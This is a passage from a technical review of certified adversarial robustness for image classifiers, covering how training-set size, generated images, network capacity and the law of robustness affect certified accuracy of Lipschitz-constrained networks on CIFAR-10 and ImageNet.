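Nearest-neighbour classification is therefore an infeasible route to robustness. A classifier that copies the label of the closest training image would be very robust if that image were always about 1 away in the ℓ2 norm, but Prach and Lampert calculate that this would take at least 10^31 images. Their figure implies that the nearest image in the full training set is typically 8 or 9 away, about 60 times the certified radius of 36/255. Reducing that distance to 1 would take 87 more doublings of the training set.

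The estimate of 10^31 training images applies to nearest-neighbour classification. It isn't a forecast for neural networks, which already certify 62% of test images with neighbours at the present distance. The estimate also depends on the intrinsic dimension staying at 28 while the dataset grows by 26 orders of magnitude, which nobody has checked.

The explanation of the logarithm is plausible but unproven. Prach and Lampert found that Lipschitz-constrained networks do better on test images with a nearby training image, at least when they measured distance by angle. But typical, easy images also tend to have close neighbours, so closeness may not be the cause. Neither intuition involves perturbations, so even if they explain the logarithm, they don't explain why certified accuracy is so much lower than clean accuracy.

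The approximation also isn't very good at this scale, since ln n is 10.8 for 50,000 images, which is not much smaller than 28. By the exact formula, each doubling should reduce the distance by about a fifth less at 50,000 images than at 48. The explanation therefore predicts shrinking gains, although the change would be hard to see in the measurements.

### Learning problems where robustness needs far more data

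Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness requires additional data in a problem so simple that one training example is enough for ordinary classification.

Each input in the problem is a list of d numbers. In one class the numbers scatter around a hidden list θ, and in the other they scatter around −θ. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d^(1/4) is about 7, so a single entry is nearly useless for telling the classes apart. But a classifier can combine all d entries in a weighted sum. If the weights are a single training example multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), the error is at most 1% with high probability.

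An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every entry by up to ε. The best attack pushes each entry against the sign of its weight, which reduces the evidence for the right class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so that sum is about d·d^(1/4). The evidence is about d before the attack, so the attacker wins once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the classifier becomes safe again once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d.

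Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm does essentially no better than chance under attack if the number of training examples, n, is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. After n examples, the learner has a best estimate of θ. If no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The two classes are then indistinguishable given the training data. The same shift works against every classifier, however much compute was used to train it.

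The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second problem, every entry is +1 or −1 and agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robust classification too. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed to be robust on them, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the MNIST part of the S-curve to photographs.

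Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on subsets of real datasets, taking the best result over several network sizes and training radii. The clearest case was SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached much higher accuracy with generated images, which is consistent with a shortage of data, although they also used a different network and much more compute.

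For constant ε, the gap in the first problem grows as √d, where d is the input dimension. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether larger gaps exist. Prach and Lampert constructed a problem where the gap grows exponentially with d under the ℓ2 norm.

In this construction, all but the last of the d entries are randomly +1 or −1, so together they form a corner of a hypercube. A secret rule φ labels each corner +1 or −1. The last entry is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

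Ordinary learning is trivial because the sign of the last entry always gives the right label. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It rounds the large entries to the nearest corner and looks up that corner's label in φ, but the learner isn't given φ. An attacker can set the last entry to zero with a perturbation of size δ, and the learner must then predict the label from the corner alone. It may be able to do so if the corner appeared in the training data, but otherwise it can only guess, because a random φ assigns labels without any pattern.

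With n training examples, the learner has seen at most n of the 2^(d−1) corners, so its average error under attack is at least

1/2 − n/2^d.

Prach and Lampert set d, the number of entries, to log₂ n rounded up, plus seven, which keeps robust accuracy below 51%. For n = 50,000 training examples, d is only 23. These 23 entries define about 4.2 million corners, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them.

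They also proved an upper bound, this time for the ℓ∞ norm. If all d entries of an input lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at radius δ, inputs of different classes must be at least 2δ apart. When a training example lies within δ of a test input, a perturbation of up to δ/2 can't move the test input closer to an example from another class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the right label. The space divides into about (1/δ)^d boxes of width δ, and with 37 times as many training examples, the chance that a test input falls in an empty box is at most 1%. For δ = 8/255 and 3,072 pixel values, that is more than 10^4,600 examples. Exponentially many examples are therefore enough, but the bound has no practical use for images.

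Prach and Lampert point out that processing exponentially many examples also takes exponential compute, so in the worst case robust learning needs exponential amounts of both. But the worst case requires a labelling rule with no pattern. The theorem averages over all possible rules φ, almost all of which are random noise. Photographs do have patterns, since seeing some horses helps a network recognise others. The theorem proves that robust learning can be infeasible even when ordinary learning is easy and a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't prove that this is the case for CIFAR-10.

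Other results on robust sample complexity are mixed. Prach and Lampert summarise one by Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in which learning a robust classifier with the largest possible margin can take d times as many examples, even though a perfect one exists. Another, by Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), shows that additional data can make an adversarially trained linear classifier worse. Raghunathan and colleagues argued in 2019 that the additional images don't need labels, because an ordinary network can label them fairly accurately.

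### Useful features that are too small to certify

To see whether CIFAR-10 resembles the hypercube, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components. These are directions in the space of pixel values, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first few capture broad patterns of light and colour, and the last ones capture variations too faint to notice. The team kept only some of the 3,072 components, then trained an ordinary network and a separate Lipschitz-constrained one on what remained. The results, in per cent, were:

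| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, training set | Certified accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network classifies 85% of test images correctly using them alone. The Lipschitz-constrained network certifies 9%, no better than chance, and does equally badly on its own training images. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't help, because the differences between classes are too small compared with the perturbation. These components behave like the last entry in the hypercube problem.

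The first 16 components show the opposite pattern. They hold 72% of the variance, and a Lipschitz-constrained network trained on them without data augmentation (random crops, flips and blanked-out patches) certifies 97% of its training images. But even an ordinary network reaches only 43% accuracy on test images. These features are large enough to certify, but as with the corners of the hypercube, what a network learns from them generalizes poorly to new images.

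Combining the first 16 components with the last 2,560 gives a dataset quite similar to the one in the theorem. Ordinary accuracy is 86%, while certified accuracy is 65% on the training set and 35% on the test set. Prach and Lampert think this indicates that CIFAR-10 shares some characteristics with their construction.

But that dataset omits components 17 to 512, which contain most of the useful robust signal. The first 512 components give 61% certified accuracy, one point less than the whole image, and they give an ordinary network 91% clean accuracy, three points less. So the faint components that no robust network can use are nearly unnecessary for ordinary accuracy too, and losing them can't explain most of the gap between 94% clean and 62% certified accuracy. A 30-point gap remains within the first 512 components, and the experiment doesn't determine how much of it comes from features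 that are too small and how much from too few images.

### Is data the bottleneck?

A network could also fail to certify test images because it lacks the capacity to fit the training images with a large enough margin. Prach and Lampert tested this by trying to overfit. They turned off data augmentation and trained for 3,000 epochs with a target margin of √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1 under the certificate formula.

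Both networks fitted the training set robustly. The perceptron was certifiably correct on almost all of it even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual 36/255. Test accuracy was much lower at every radius. Schmidt and colleagues saw the same pattern in adversarial training, but here the robustness on the training images is proven, so it can't be the result of a weak attack.

The claim that Lipschitz-constrained networks have enough capacity conflicts with some other reports. Hu and colleagues write that such models often underfit even small datasets such as CIFAR-100. Training length may explain part of the disagreement. Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting seems to take very many epochs, so a network that underfits after a short run may have enough capacity but need more training.

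Another experiment tested whether the architecture prevents networks from generalising, using one Lipschitz-constrained network and changing only the loss function. When the loss rescaled the scores so that tiny margins counted as much as large ones, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. With a different setting of the same loss, it reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. So the network can generalise well, and similar networks can fit the training set robustly, but no setting achieved both high clean and high certified accuracy.

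In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, Prach (2025) concludes from these experiments that the amount of data is currently "the main bottleneck". He also proved that networks with a commonly used activation function can't represent certain simple functions, and designed a replacement that removes this limitation. The replacement barely improved certified accuracy, which suggests that this particular limitation on the networks' capacity was not what kept their accuracy low.

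The inference is reasonable for the networks in the study, but Prach and Lampert acknowledge a gap in it. Fitting 50,000 images robustly shows that a network has enough capacity for those images, but not that it could represent a rule that works on all images of cats and horses. They expect larger models to help once the training data grows by a few orders of magnitude. Capacity may already have limited their own run on generated images, where the gains faded at a million images with the network size fixed.

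Other evidence suggests that networks trained on 50,000 images can certify much more than 62%. The 256M-parameter LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues certifies 73.2% at the same radius without generated images. This 11-point gain is more than two doublings of the data would add under the five-point rule, and it came from a different design and a larger network. Prach also notes that randomized smoothing gets higher estimated robust accuracy from the same images, and concludes that better models are possible with limited data. If so, data can't be the only limit on Lipschitz-constrained networks. The thesis also says that longer training and more parameters generally improve robust classifiers.

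*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that enlarging an older Lipschitz-constrained network from 2.6M to 41.3M parameters added 6 points of certified accuracy, or about 1.5 points per doubling. Prach and Lampert gained more than three times as much from doubling the data, but the two studies used different networks and training, so the comparison is only suggestive. The 2025 paper argues that robust training needs both about ten times more data and larger architectures than researchers currently use. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) draw a similar conclusion from theory, which is that lowering a network's Lipschitz constant takes more data and also more parameters, in inverse proportion to the constant.

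Prach and Lampert found that, for two networks of fixed size, adding training images raised certified accuracy far more than making more passes over the same images, up to at least 50,000 images. "Bottleneck" is probably the wrong word for this result, because it suggests that nothing else helps until the data grows. They didn't vary network size and dataset size together, so they couldn't measure how much a larger network adds at each amount of data.

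## Generated images, longer training and larger models in combination

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues varied network size, training length and data together to see how they interact, using generated images as the additional data, in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). Their 2024 version of the study, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, adds smaller sets of generated images and a test of bound propagation.

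### Eighty-four training runs

Most of the runs used one of two Lipschitz-constrained designs on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. LOT is a convolutional network with orthogonal weights, so each layer preserves the length of its input vector. GloroNet estimates the Lipschitz constant of each layer during training and builds the resulting certificate into the loss. LOT had 10, 20 or 40 layers, and GloroNet came in four sizes from 6 to 18 blocks, the largest twice as wide as the others. Each network trained for one, two or three times its usual number of epochs.

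The generated images came from a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its FID, a measure of image quality, is 1.79. Each network had access to 0, 1M, 5M or 10M of these images. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, and in the runs with generated data, 35,000 of them were generated and 15,000 were real. A larger pool therefore repeats generated images less often without increasing the compute per epoch.

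These are the certified accuracies, in per cent, for the 40-layer LOT network:

| Epochs | No generated images | 1M | 5M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.53 | 67.34 | 67.47 | 67.58 |
| 400 | 64.47 | 68.39 | 68.66 | 68.51 |
| 600 | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |

Without generated images, tripling the training length did nothing. With 5M images, it added 1.6 points.

Altstidl and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they estimate that small changes, such as a different random seed, can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. A single comparison in the table is therefore weak evidence. Averaging the results for 1M, 5M and 10M images reduces the noise. The next table uses those averages to show how many percentage points each network gained when its training length tripled:

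| Network | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| LOT, 10 layers | 0.36 | 1.97 |
| LOT, 20 layers | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| LOT, 40 layers | −0.14 | 1.54 |
| GloroNet, 6 blocks | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| GloroNet, 12 blocks | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| GloroNet, 18 blocks | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| GloroNet, 18 blocks, double width | 0.12 | 1.15 |

All seven networks gained more from longer training when their training data included generated images. If the images did not affect this gain, the chance of seeing this result in all seven networks would be 1 in 128.

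For LOT, enlarging the network helped less than adding generated images. A 10-layer LOT network trained for 200 epochs without generated images has a certified accuracy of 63.45%. Adding 5M generated images raises this by 2.5 points, quadrupling the depth by 1.1 and tripling the epochs by 0.4. Making all three changes at once raises it by 5.6 points, 1.7 more than the 3.9-point sum of the separate gains.

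### Why a million images were enough

Going from 5M to 10M generated images changed certified accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average across the LOT and GloroNet runs, and by no more than 0.5 points in any run. Going from 1M to 5M raised certified accuracy by about 0.2 points for LOT and lowered it by 0.1 for GloroNet. The 2023 version of the study stressed that 1M was usually not the best amount. The 2024 version, which also tested sets of 50,000 to 500,000 images, describes the gains beyond 1M as mostly negligible, which fits the results better.

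Generated images helped far less than real photographs did in Prach and Lampert's measurements, where each doubling of the data added about five points. Adding a million generated images to 50,000 real ones is 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points on that trend. The 40-layer LOT network gained 4.5, about as much as one doubling of the real images would add. Going to 10M generated images would have added another 16 points on the same trend, but it added only 0.1.

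The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the discrepancy is large and has a plausible explanation. The diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. It can recombine and vary what they show, but it has no other information about what horses or trucks look like. The flat curve beyond 1M generated images is therefore weak evidence of what ten million new photographs would do.

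A larger pool might also help more if training were longer. In 600 epochs, a LOT network trains on 21M generated images, counting repeats. That is 21 passes through a pool of 1M but only about two through a pool of 10M, so 600 epochs may be too few for repetition to make the smaller pool less useful. This is less likely for GloroNet, which did just as well with 1M images as with 10M even in its longest runs, when it trained on each image in the 1M pool 84 times.

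Brau and colleagues write that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated samples, which seems to contradict this result. But the experiment they cite, described below, varied the share of generated images in each training batch rather than the number of distinct images, and accuracy fell when the share reached 100%. Brau and colleagues also conclude that generated data probably can't be scaled indefinitely.

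### The generalization gap as a predictor

The best predictor that Altstidl and colleagues found for how much a network gains from generated images was the generalization gap, the difference between a network's clean accuracy on training images and on test images. Networks whose gap shrank more with generated images also gained more certified accuracy.

The team fitted a straight line for each design. Most of the slopes were similar, but the intercepts differed, so predicting the gain for a new design requires first running it with generated data to find its line. The rule is more useful as a diagnosis that generated images help by reducing overfitting and stop helping once little overfitting remains.

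Training on about a million images nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy in these networks. The best LOT network classifies 81% of clean test images correctly, so with almost no gap it must also misclassify a large share of its training images. Improving it further requires a better fit to the training data, which more images of the same kind can't provide. Prach and Lampert found that Lipschitz-constrained networks can fit 50,000 images robustly, which is compatible with this result because fitting a million is harder.

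Adversarial training appears to saturate later. Altstidl and colleagues cite 2021 results in which two adversarially trained WideResNets gained about 2.5 points when the number of generated images rose from 1M to 100M. They suggest that the Lipschitz constraint explains the difference. Bounding the slope restricts the class of functions enough that the training loss must approach the test loss for all of them as the dataset grows. The theorem doesn't give the number of images needed for this on CIFAR-10, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

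They conclude that certified robustness is considerably harder to scale than empirical robustness, because once more data stops helping, only larger models and better algorithms can. Their evidence covers a narrow range, since they trained every network on a single GPU and the 20-layer LOT network has only 18M parameters. A network with more capacity might still benefit from a second million images.

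The team also compared the best 40-layer LOT network trained only on real images with the best one trained on real and generated images. Out of 10,000 test images, the number correctly classified and certified rose from 6,453 to 6,905. The second network added 698 images to this count and lost 246. Of the 698, the first network had already classified 573 correctly, but with too small a margin to certify them.

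Meanwhile, other images went from wrong to correct without a large enough margin to be certified, and they replaced the ones that became certified. The number of correct but uncertified images therefore fell only from 1,268 to 1,237. Generated data raised clean and certified accuracy by similar amounts, so the gap between them narrowed only from 12.7 to 12.4 points.

### The ℓ∞ networks

Altstidl and colleagues also trained two network designs, ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet, for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Each neuron in an ℓ∞-distance network computes the largest difference between its inputs and a list of stored values, so its output can't change by more than the largest change in any input. SortNet generalises this by sorting the differences and taking a weighted sum. They trained SortNet with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce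 overfitting.

The table lists certified accuracy in per cent. The last column uses whichever of the three generated datasets gave the best result, which biases its figures slightly upward.

| Network | Epochs | No generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance | 800 | 34.25 | 36.98 |
| ℓ∞-distance | 1,600 | 34.00 | 37.53 |
| SortNet, dropout | 3,000 | 39.72 | 41.32 |
| SortNet, dropout | 6,000 | 39.05 | 40.70 |
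| SortNet, no dropout | 3,000 | 37.44 | 41.71 |
| SortNet, no dropout | 6,000 | 36.50 | 41.78 |

Doubling the training length lowered certified accuracy in every case without generated images. With generated images, longer training helped the ℓ∞-distance network, made almost no difference to SortNet without dropout, and hurt SortNet with dropout.

The effect of dropout depends on data in the same way. With real images only, the shorter SortNet runs lost 2.3 points when dropout was removed, and their generalization gap grew from about 4 to 13 points. With generated images, removing dropout gained 0.4 points. A restriction that reduces overfitting on 50,000 images can limit what a network learns from a larger set.

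The largest gain in the table is 5.3 points, for SortNet without dropout at 6,000 epochs, but part of that gain only recovers lost accuracy. The best SortNet with generated images beats the best one without them by 2.1 points. It reaches 41.78% certified accuracy, far below the 73.71% accuracy under attack that adversarial training has reached at this radius.

The study has no evidence on how size affects these designs, because the team judged that larger versions would take too much compute to train. The designs consist mostly of fully connected layers, which were 5,120 neurons wide in this study, and the number of weights in such layers grows with the square of the width. On CIFAR-100, where the team tried only one training length, generated images raised SortNet without dropout from 9.2% to 17.3% and the ℓ∞-distance network from 9.4% to 10.5%.

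By contrast, certified accuracy fell when the team added generated images to the training data for MTL-IBP, a bound propagation method that trains on a weighted mix of an attack-based loss and the interval bounds described earlier. Certified accuracy was 35.08% without generated images, 32.04% with 100,000 and zero with 5 million. Clean accuracy rose from 54% to 95% over the same range, which is about what an ordinary network achieves.

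That looks more like a failure of the robustness term in the loss during training than a real effect of additional data. Doubling the epochs postponed the collapse, so it may depend on how the training schedule interacts with the size of the dataset. The team tried few configurations and stopped verification after 24 hours, which left several results incomplete. The experiment shows that a recipe for Lipschitz-constrained networks can't be applied unchanged to bound propagation, but it doesn't rule out using generated images with bound propagation.

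### Adding capacity and images to one network

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, gained much more from generated images with a larger network. Their network is the one with 78.1% certified accuracy that Prach and Lampert cite. Their group later built LipNeXt.

Hu and colleagues started from LiResNet, a Lipschitz-constrained network with 12 convolutional blocks. Its designers had found that adding blocks soon stopped helping, even though the network couldn't fully fit the CIFAR-10 training set. Hu and colleagues suspected that the Lipschitz bound of each block is slightly too high. These overestimates multiply with depth, so training restricts a deep network more than necessary.

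They therefore added capacity near the end of the network, with eight fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons each. These layers hold about 34M weights but take little compute, because a fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image.

The team then made the weights of the fully connected layers orthogonal and changed how the network uses generated images. The certified accuracies after each change, in per cent at a radius of 36/255, were:

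| Change, added to those above | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, already with generated images | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Eight fully connected layers | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Orthogonal weights in the layers leading up to them | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| Orthogonal weights in the eight layers too | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Better image generator | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| Removal of the least convincing generated images | 76.5 | 48.5 |
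| Three generated images per real one, instead of one | 78.1 | 50.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the additional layers account for 3.4 points, orthogonal weights for 2.2 and better use of generated images for 2.5. Using sixteen additional layers instead of eight gained only another 0.3 points, so the returns from adding capacity this way also diminish.

The table understates the importance of data, because the starting network was already trained with generated images. When Hu and colleagues trained the final network on real images alone, its certified accuracy was 69.2%. Generated images therefore add 8.9 points for this network, about twice as much as they added for the largest LOT network. The larger network trained without generated images also does slightly worse than the original LiResNet trained with them.

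The ablation lacks a run of the original LiResNet without generated images, which a clean measurement of the interaction would also need. The largest GloroNet of Altstidl and colleagues is a rough substitute, since it is a LiResNet with more but narrower blocks. It reached 65.2% without generated images and 68.1% with them. The recipe's network is ahead by 4 points without generated images and by 10 with them. Differences in training and filtering account for some of this, but the pattern fits the LOT and GloroNet runs, where size and data also helped more together than separately.

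The recipe's network has 82.3% empirical robust accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most about four points.

### Are generated images better or just easier?

Hu and colleagues noticed that training accuracy rises faster on generated images than on real ones, and concluded that the generated images are easier to classify on average. They think this is why the generated images help, rather than higher image quality. A Lipschitz-constrained network has a limited ability to produce large margins, and uses much of it on unusual images and images close to the boundary between classes. When a larger share of the images are easy, the network can use more of that ability to make the boundary robust for typical images.

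In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from a similar diagnosis. They prove that the minimum of a loss that penalises small margins is higher for a class of networks with little capacity, so such a network can't give every training image a large margin. Their loss function stops rewarding additional margin on images that already have plenty. Altstidl and colleagues had recommended something similar after finding that many test images had certified radii well beyond the target.

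The number of distinct images must affect certified accuracy, as well as how easy the images are. In the LOT and GloroNet runs, 70% of the images in every epoch were generated, whatever the size of the pool. The mix of easy and hard images stayed the same as the pool grew towards a million, but certified accuracy still improved.

Real images remain useful. The recipe's network reached 75.4% when trained on generated images alone, 6 points better than on real images alone but almost 3 points worse than on the best mix. Altstidl and colleagues found that the best share of generated images was about 70%, close to the recipe's 75%. They also found that generated images alone beat real images alone.

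### Outside information in the filter

Hu and colleagues filtered out unconvincing generated images with a large classifier that other researchers had trained on 940 million photographs. They retrained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, then scored each image by the probability that the classifier gave to the intended label. They left the lowest-scoring 20% out of training.

Strictly speaking, filtering images with this classifier brings in outside information, because the classifier relies on features it learned from photographs that aren't in CIFAR-10. The certified network's 78.1% therefore isn't directly comparable with results that use no such filter.

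The measured effect of filtering is small, though. On CIFAR-10, it added 0.3 points with the older generator and 0.4 with the better one. On CIFAR-100, it added 1.1 and 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger effect on CIFAR-100 to its greater number of classes, which leads the generator to produce more images that don't match their labels. Without filtering, a network trained on equal shares of real images and images from the better generator reached 76.1% on CIFAR-10, 6.9 points more than with real images only. This required no outside images, because the team trained the diffusion model on CIFAR-10 alone.

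The filter could have a larger effect than the one measured. The team tested higher shares of generated images only with the filter, and wrong labels should do more harm when generated images make up three quarters of each batch. They also didn't compare their filter with one trained only on CIFAR-10, which would separate the benefit of removing bad images from that of outside knowledge. Altstidl and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their 1M images at random from a pool of 5M.

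Image quality mattered about as much as filtering. Switching from the older generator (FID 3.27) to the better one (FID 1.79) gained 0.5 or 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. Two quality levels are too few to fit a quality term like the one in the adversarial scaling law.

### Larger gains at larger radii

Results for newer networks show what generated images do at several radii. BRONet, the 68M-parameter network of Lai and colleagues, is one of those that Hu and colleagues list for comparison with LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, its accuracies in per cent are:

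| Training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| Real and generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| Gain | 5.6 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 12.0 |

The gain at the largest radius is twice the gain in clean accuracy. LipNeXt with 256M parameters shows the same pattern. This would be expected from the learning problem of Schmidt and colleagues, in which larger radii require more examples. Other training settings may also differ between the two rows and could explain some of the pattern.

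Unlike in the LOT runs, generated images narrowed the gap between clean and certified accuracy here, from 11.0 to 8.9 points at 36/255 and from 39.1 to 32.7 points at 108/255.

The same tables separate the effect of the method of imposing the constraint from the effect of the network around it. When Lai and colleagues trained a 59M-parameter network with LOT layers on generated images as well, it reached 76.4%, compared with 69.05% for the best LOT network in the earlier study. Six other methods, in networks with 68M to 83M parameters, reached between 76.6% and 78.3%. With plenty of images and capacity, the choice of method makes a difference of about two points.

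On ImageNet, generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%. ImageNet already has about 1.3 million real training images, so the saturation near a million images on CIFAR-10 isn't a general threshold. A dataset with 1,000 classes and more varied pictures probably needs many more images before the gains level off.

### When additional training compute pays

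Generating new images takes compute, but training on them takes no extra compute in these experiments, since an epoch has the same length with or without them. The added images make further training more effective. Tripling the compute for the 40-layer LOT network gained about 1.5 points with generated images. It gained nothing on real images, which agrees with the flattening that Prach and Lampert saw when they only added epochs.

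The return is still modest, at roughly one point per doubling of compute. For that network, averaged over the three generated datasets, the first doubling of training length gained 1.1 points, and the increase from 400 to 600 epochs gained another 0.5. Nearly every design did best at its longest training time, so results had levelled off with the number of images but not with the number of training steps.

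They also used little compute by the standards of adversarial training. Altstidl and colleagues report one to two days per run on a single A100 GPU. Two days at the GPU's peak speed is at most about 5·10^19 operations, one twenty-fifth of the compute in the largest adversarial training run on CIFAR-10.

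## Larger Lipschitz-constrained networks

Altstidl and colleagues trained every network on a single GPU, so their results can't show whether much larger networks would have done better still. There is some theoretical reason to expect so, because a network needs more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than just to fit it, and may need still more for a Lipschitz certificate to prove its robustness. Until about 2024, though, the largest certified networks did little better than networks a tenth of their size. LipNeXt, published in 2026, is the first Lipschitz-constrained design whose certified accuracy rose steadily as it was scaled up to a billion parameters.

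### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A function with about n adjustable parameters can generally fit n training points, since each point gives one equation to satisfy. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n·d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input.

Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ², meaning a part that the inputs don't determine. Take any family of functions described by p parameters. With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared error on the training data is below the noise level by at least γ has a Lipschitz constant of

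L ≥ (γ/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lowest slope that the law allows, and keeping the slope constant takes about nd parameters. Since the certified radius is proportional to the margin divided by L, the largest radius that the law allows at a given margin grows as √p.

The theorem assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly, which is true of ordinary neural networks. It also requires some label noise, because otherwise a small family could contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. For d-dimensional inputs and a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of deviating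 from the average by t or more must be at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the training points have random labels of +1 or −1. Isoperimetry prevents a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L from being close to +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and close to −1 on another, so the chance that it fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly e^p functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

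Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters are enough to fit the training data smoothly. In high dimensions, random points are far apart, so a function can have a gentle bump of the right height at every training point. Storing the d coordinates and label of all n points takes n(d+1) numbers. Such a function would be useless on new images because it is zero away from the training points, so a network that satisfies the law may still generalise badly.

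The factor d depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data. A network with as many parameters as training points can satisfy this weaker bound with a constant slope. The original theorem's restriction to squared error and a single output matters less, because *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers functions with several outputs, such as one score per class.

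### What the law predicts for images

Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, so applying the law requires a guess at their effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke call this "highly speculative". For MNIST's 60,000 training images, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a prediction of 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. The prediction is somewhat high, but much closer than the rule of one parameter per training image.

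For ImageNet, they assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the 200,000 pixel values in each image. They estimated that a robust network would need 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks of the time had 10^8 to 10^9. They suggested that robust ImageNet networks might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Using the standard ImageNet training set, which has about 1.3 million images, instead of 14 million images lowers the estimate about tenfold. Bubeck and Sellke cite a measured effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, but they use a higher value because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. With a dimension of 40 and 1.3 million images, the requirement would be about 50 million parameters.

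For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, the law gives about 150 million parameters if the dimension is the number of pixel values, 3,072, and 1.4 million if it is the intrinsic dimension of 28 that Prach and Lampert measured. Many certified networks exceed the lower figure, which is compatible with Prach and Lampert's finding that their networks could fit all 50,000 images robustly. The law gives a good reason to think that capacity can limit robustness, but we can't use it to find the size at which the limit stops mattering.

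### Additional capacity for the proof

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, argues that even a network with a perfectly robust decision boundary may need more capacity before a Lipschitz certificate can prove its robustness. In his example, one class of points in the plane lies in the lower left quadrant and the other in the remaining three, with every point at least ε from the boundary between them. The function max(x₁, x₂) is negative for the first class and positive for the second, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it exactly, so two neurons are enough for perfect robust classification.

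The certificate covers a point when the function's value there is at least ε from zero. For ε = 1, the prediction at (0.8, 0.8) is robust because the nearest point on the boundary, the corner at the origin, is 1.13 away. But the certificate fails because the function's value is only 0.8. The points at distance 1 from the corner form a circular arc, while the points where the function equals 1 form a right angle.

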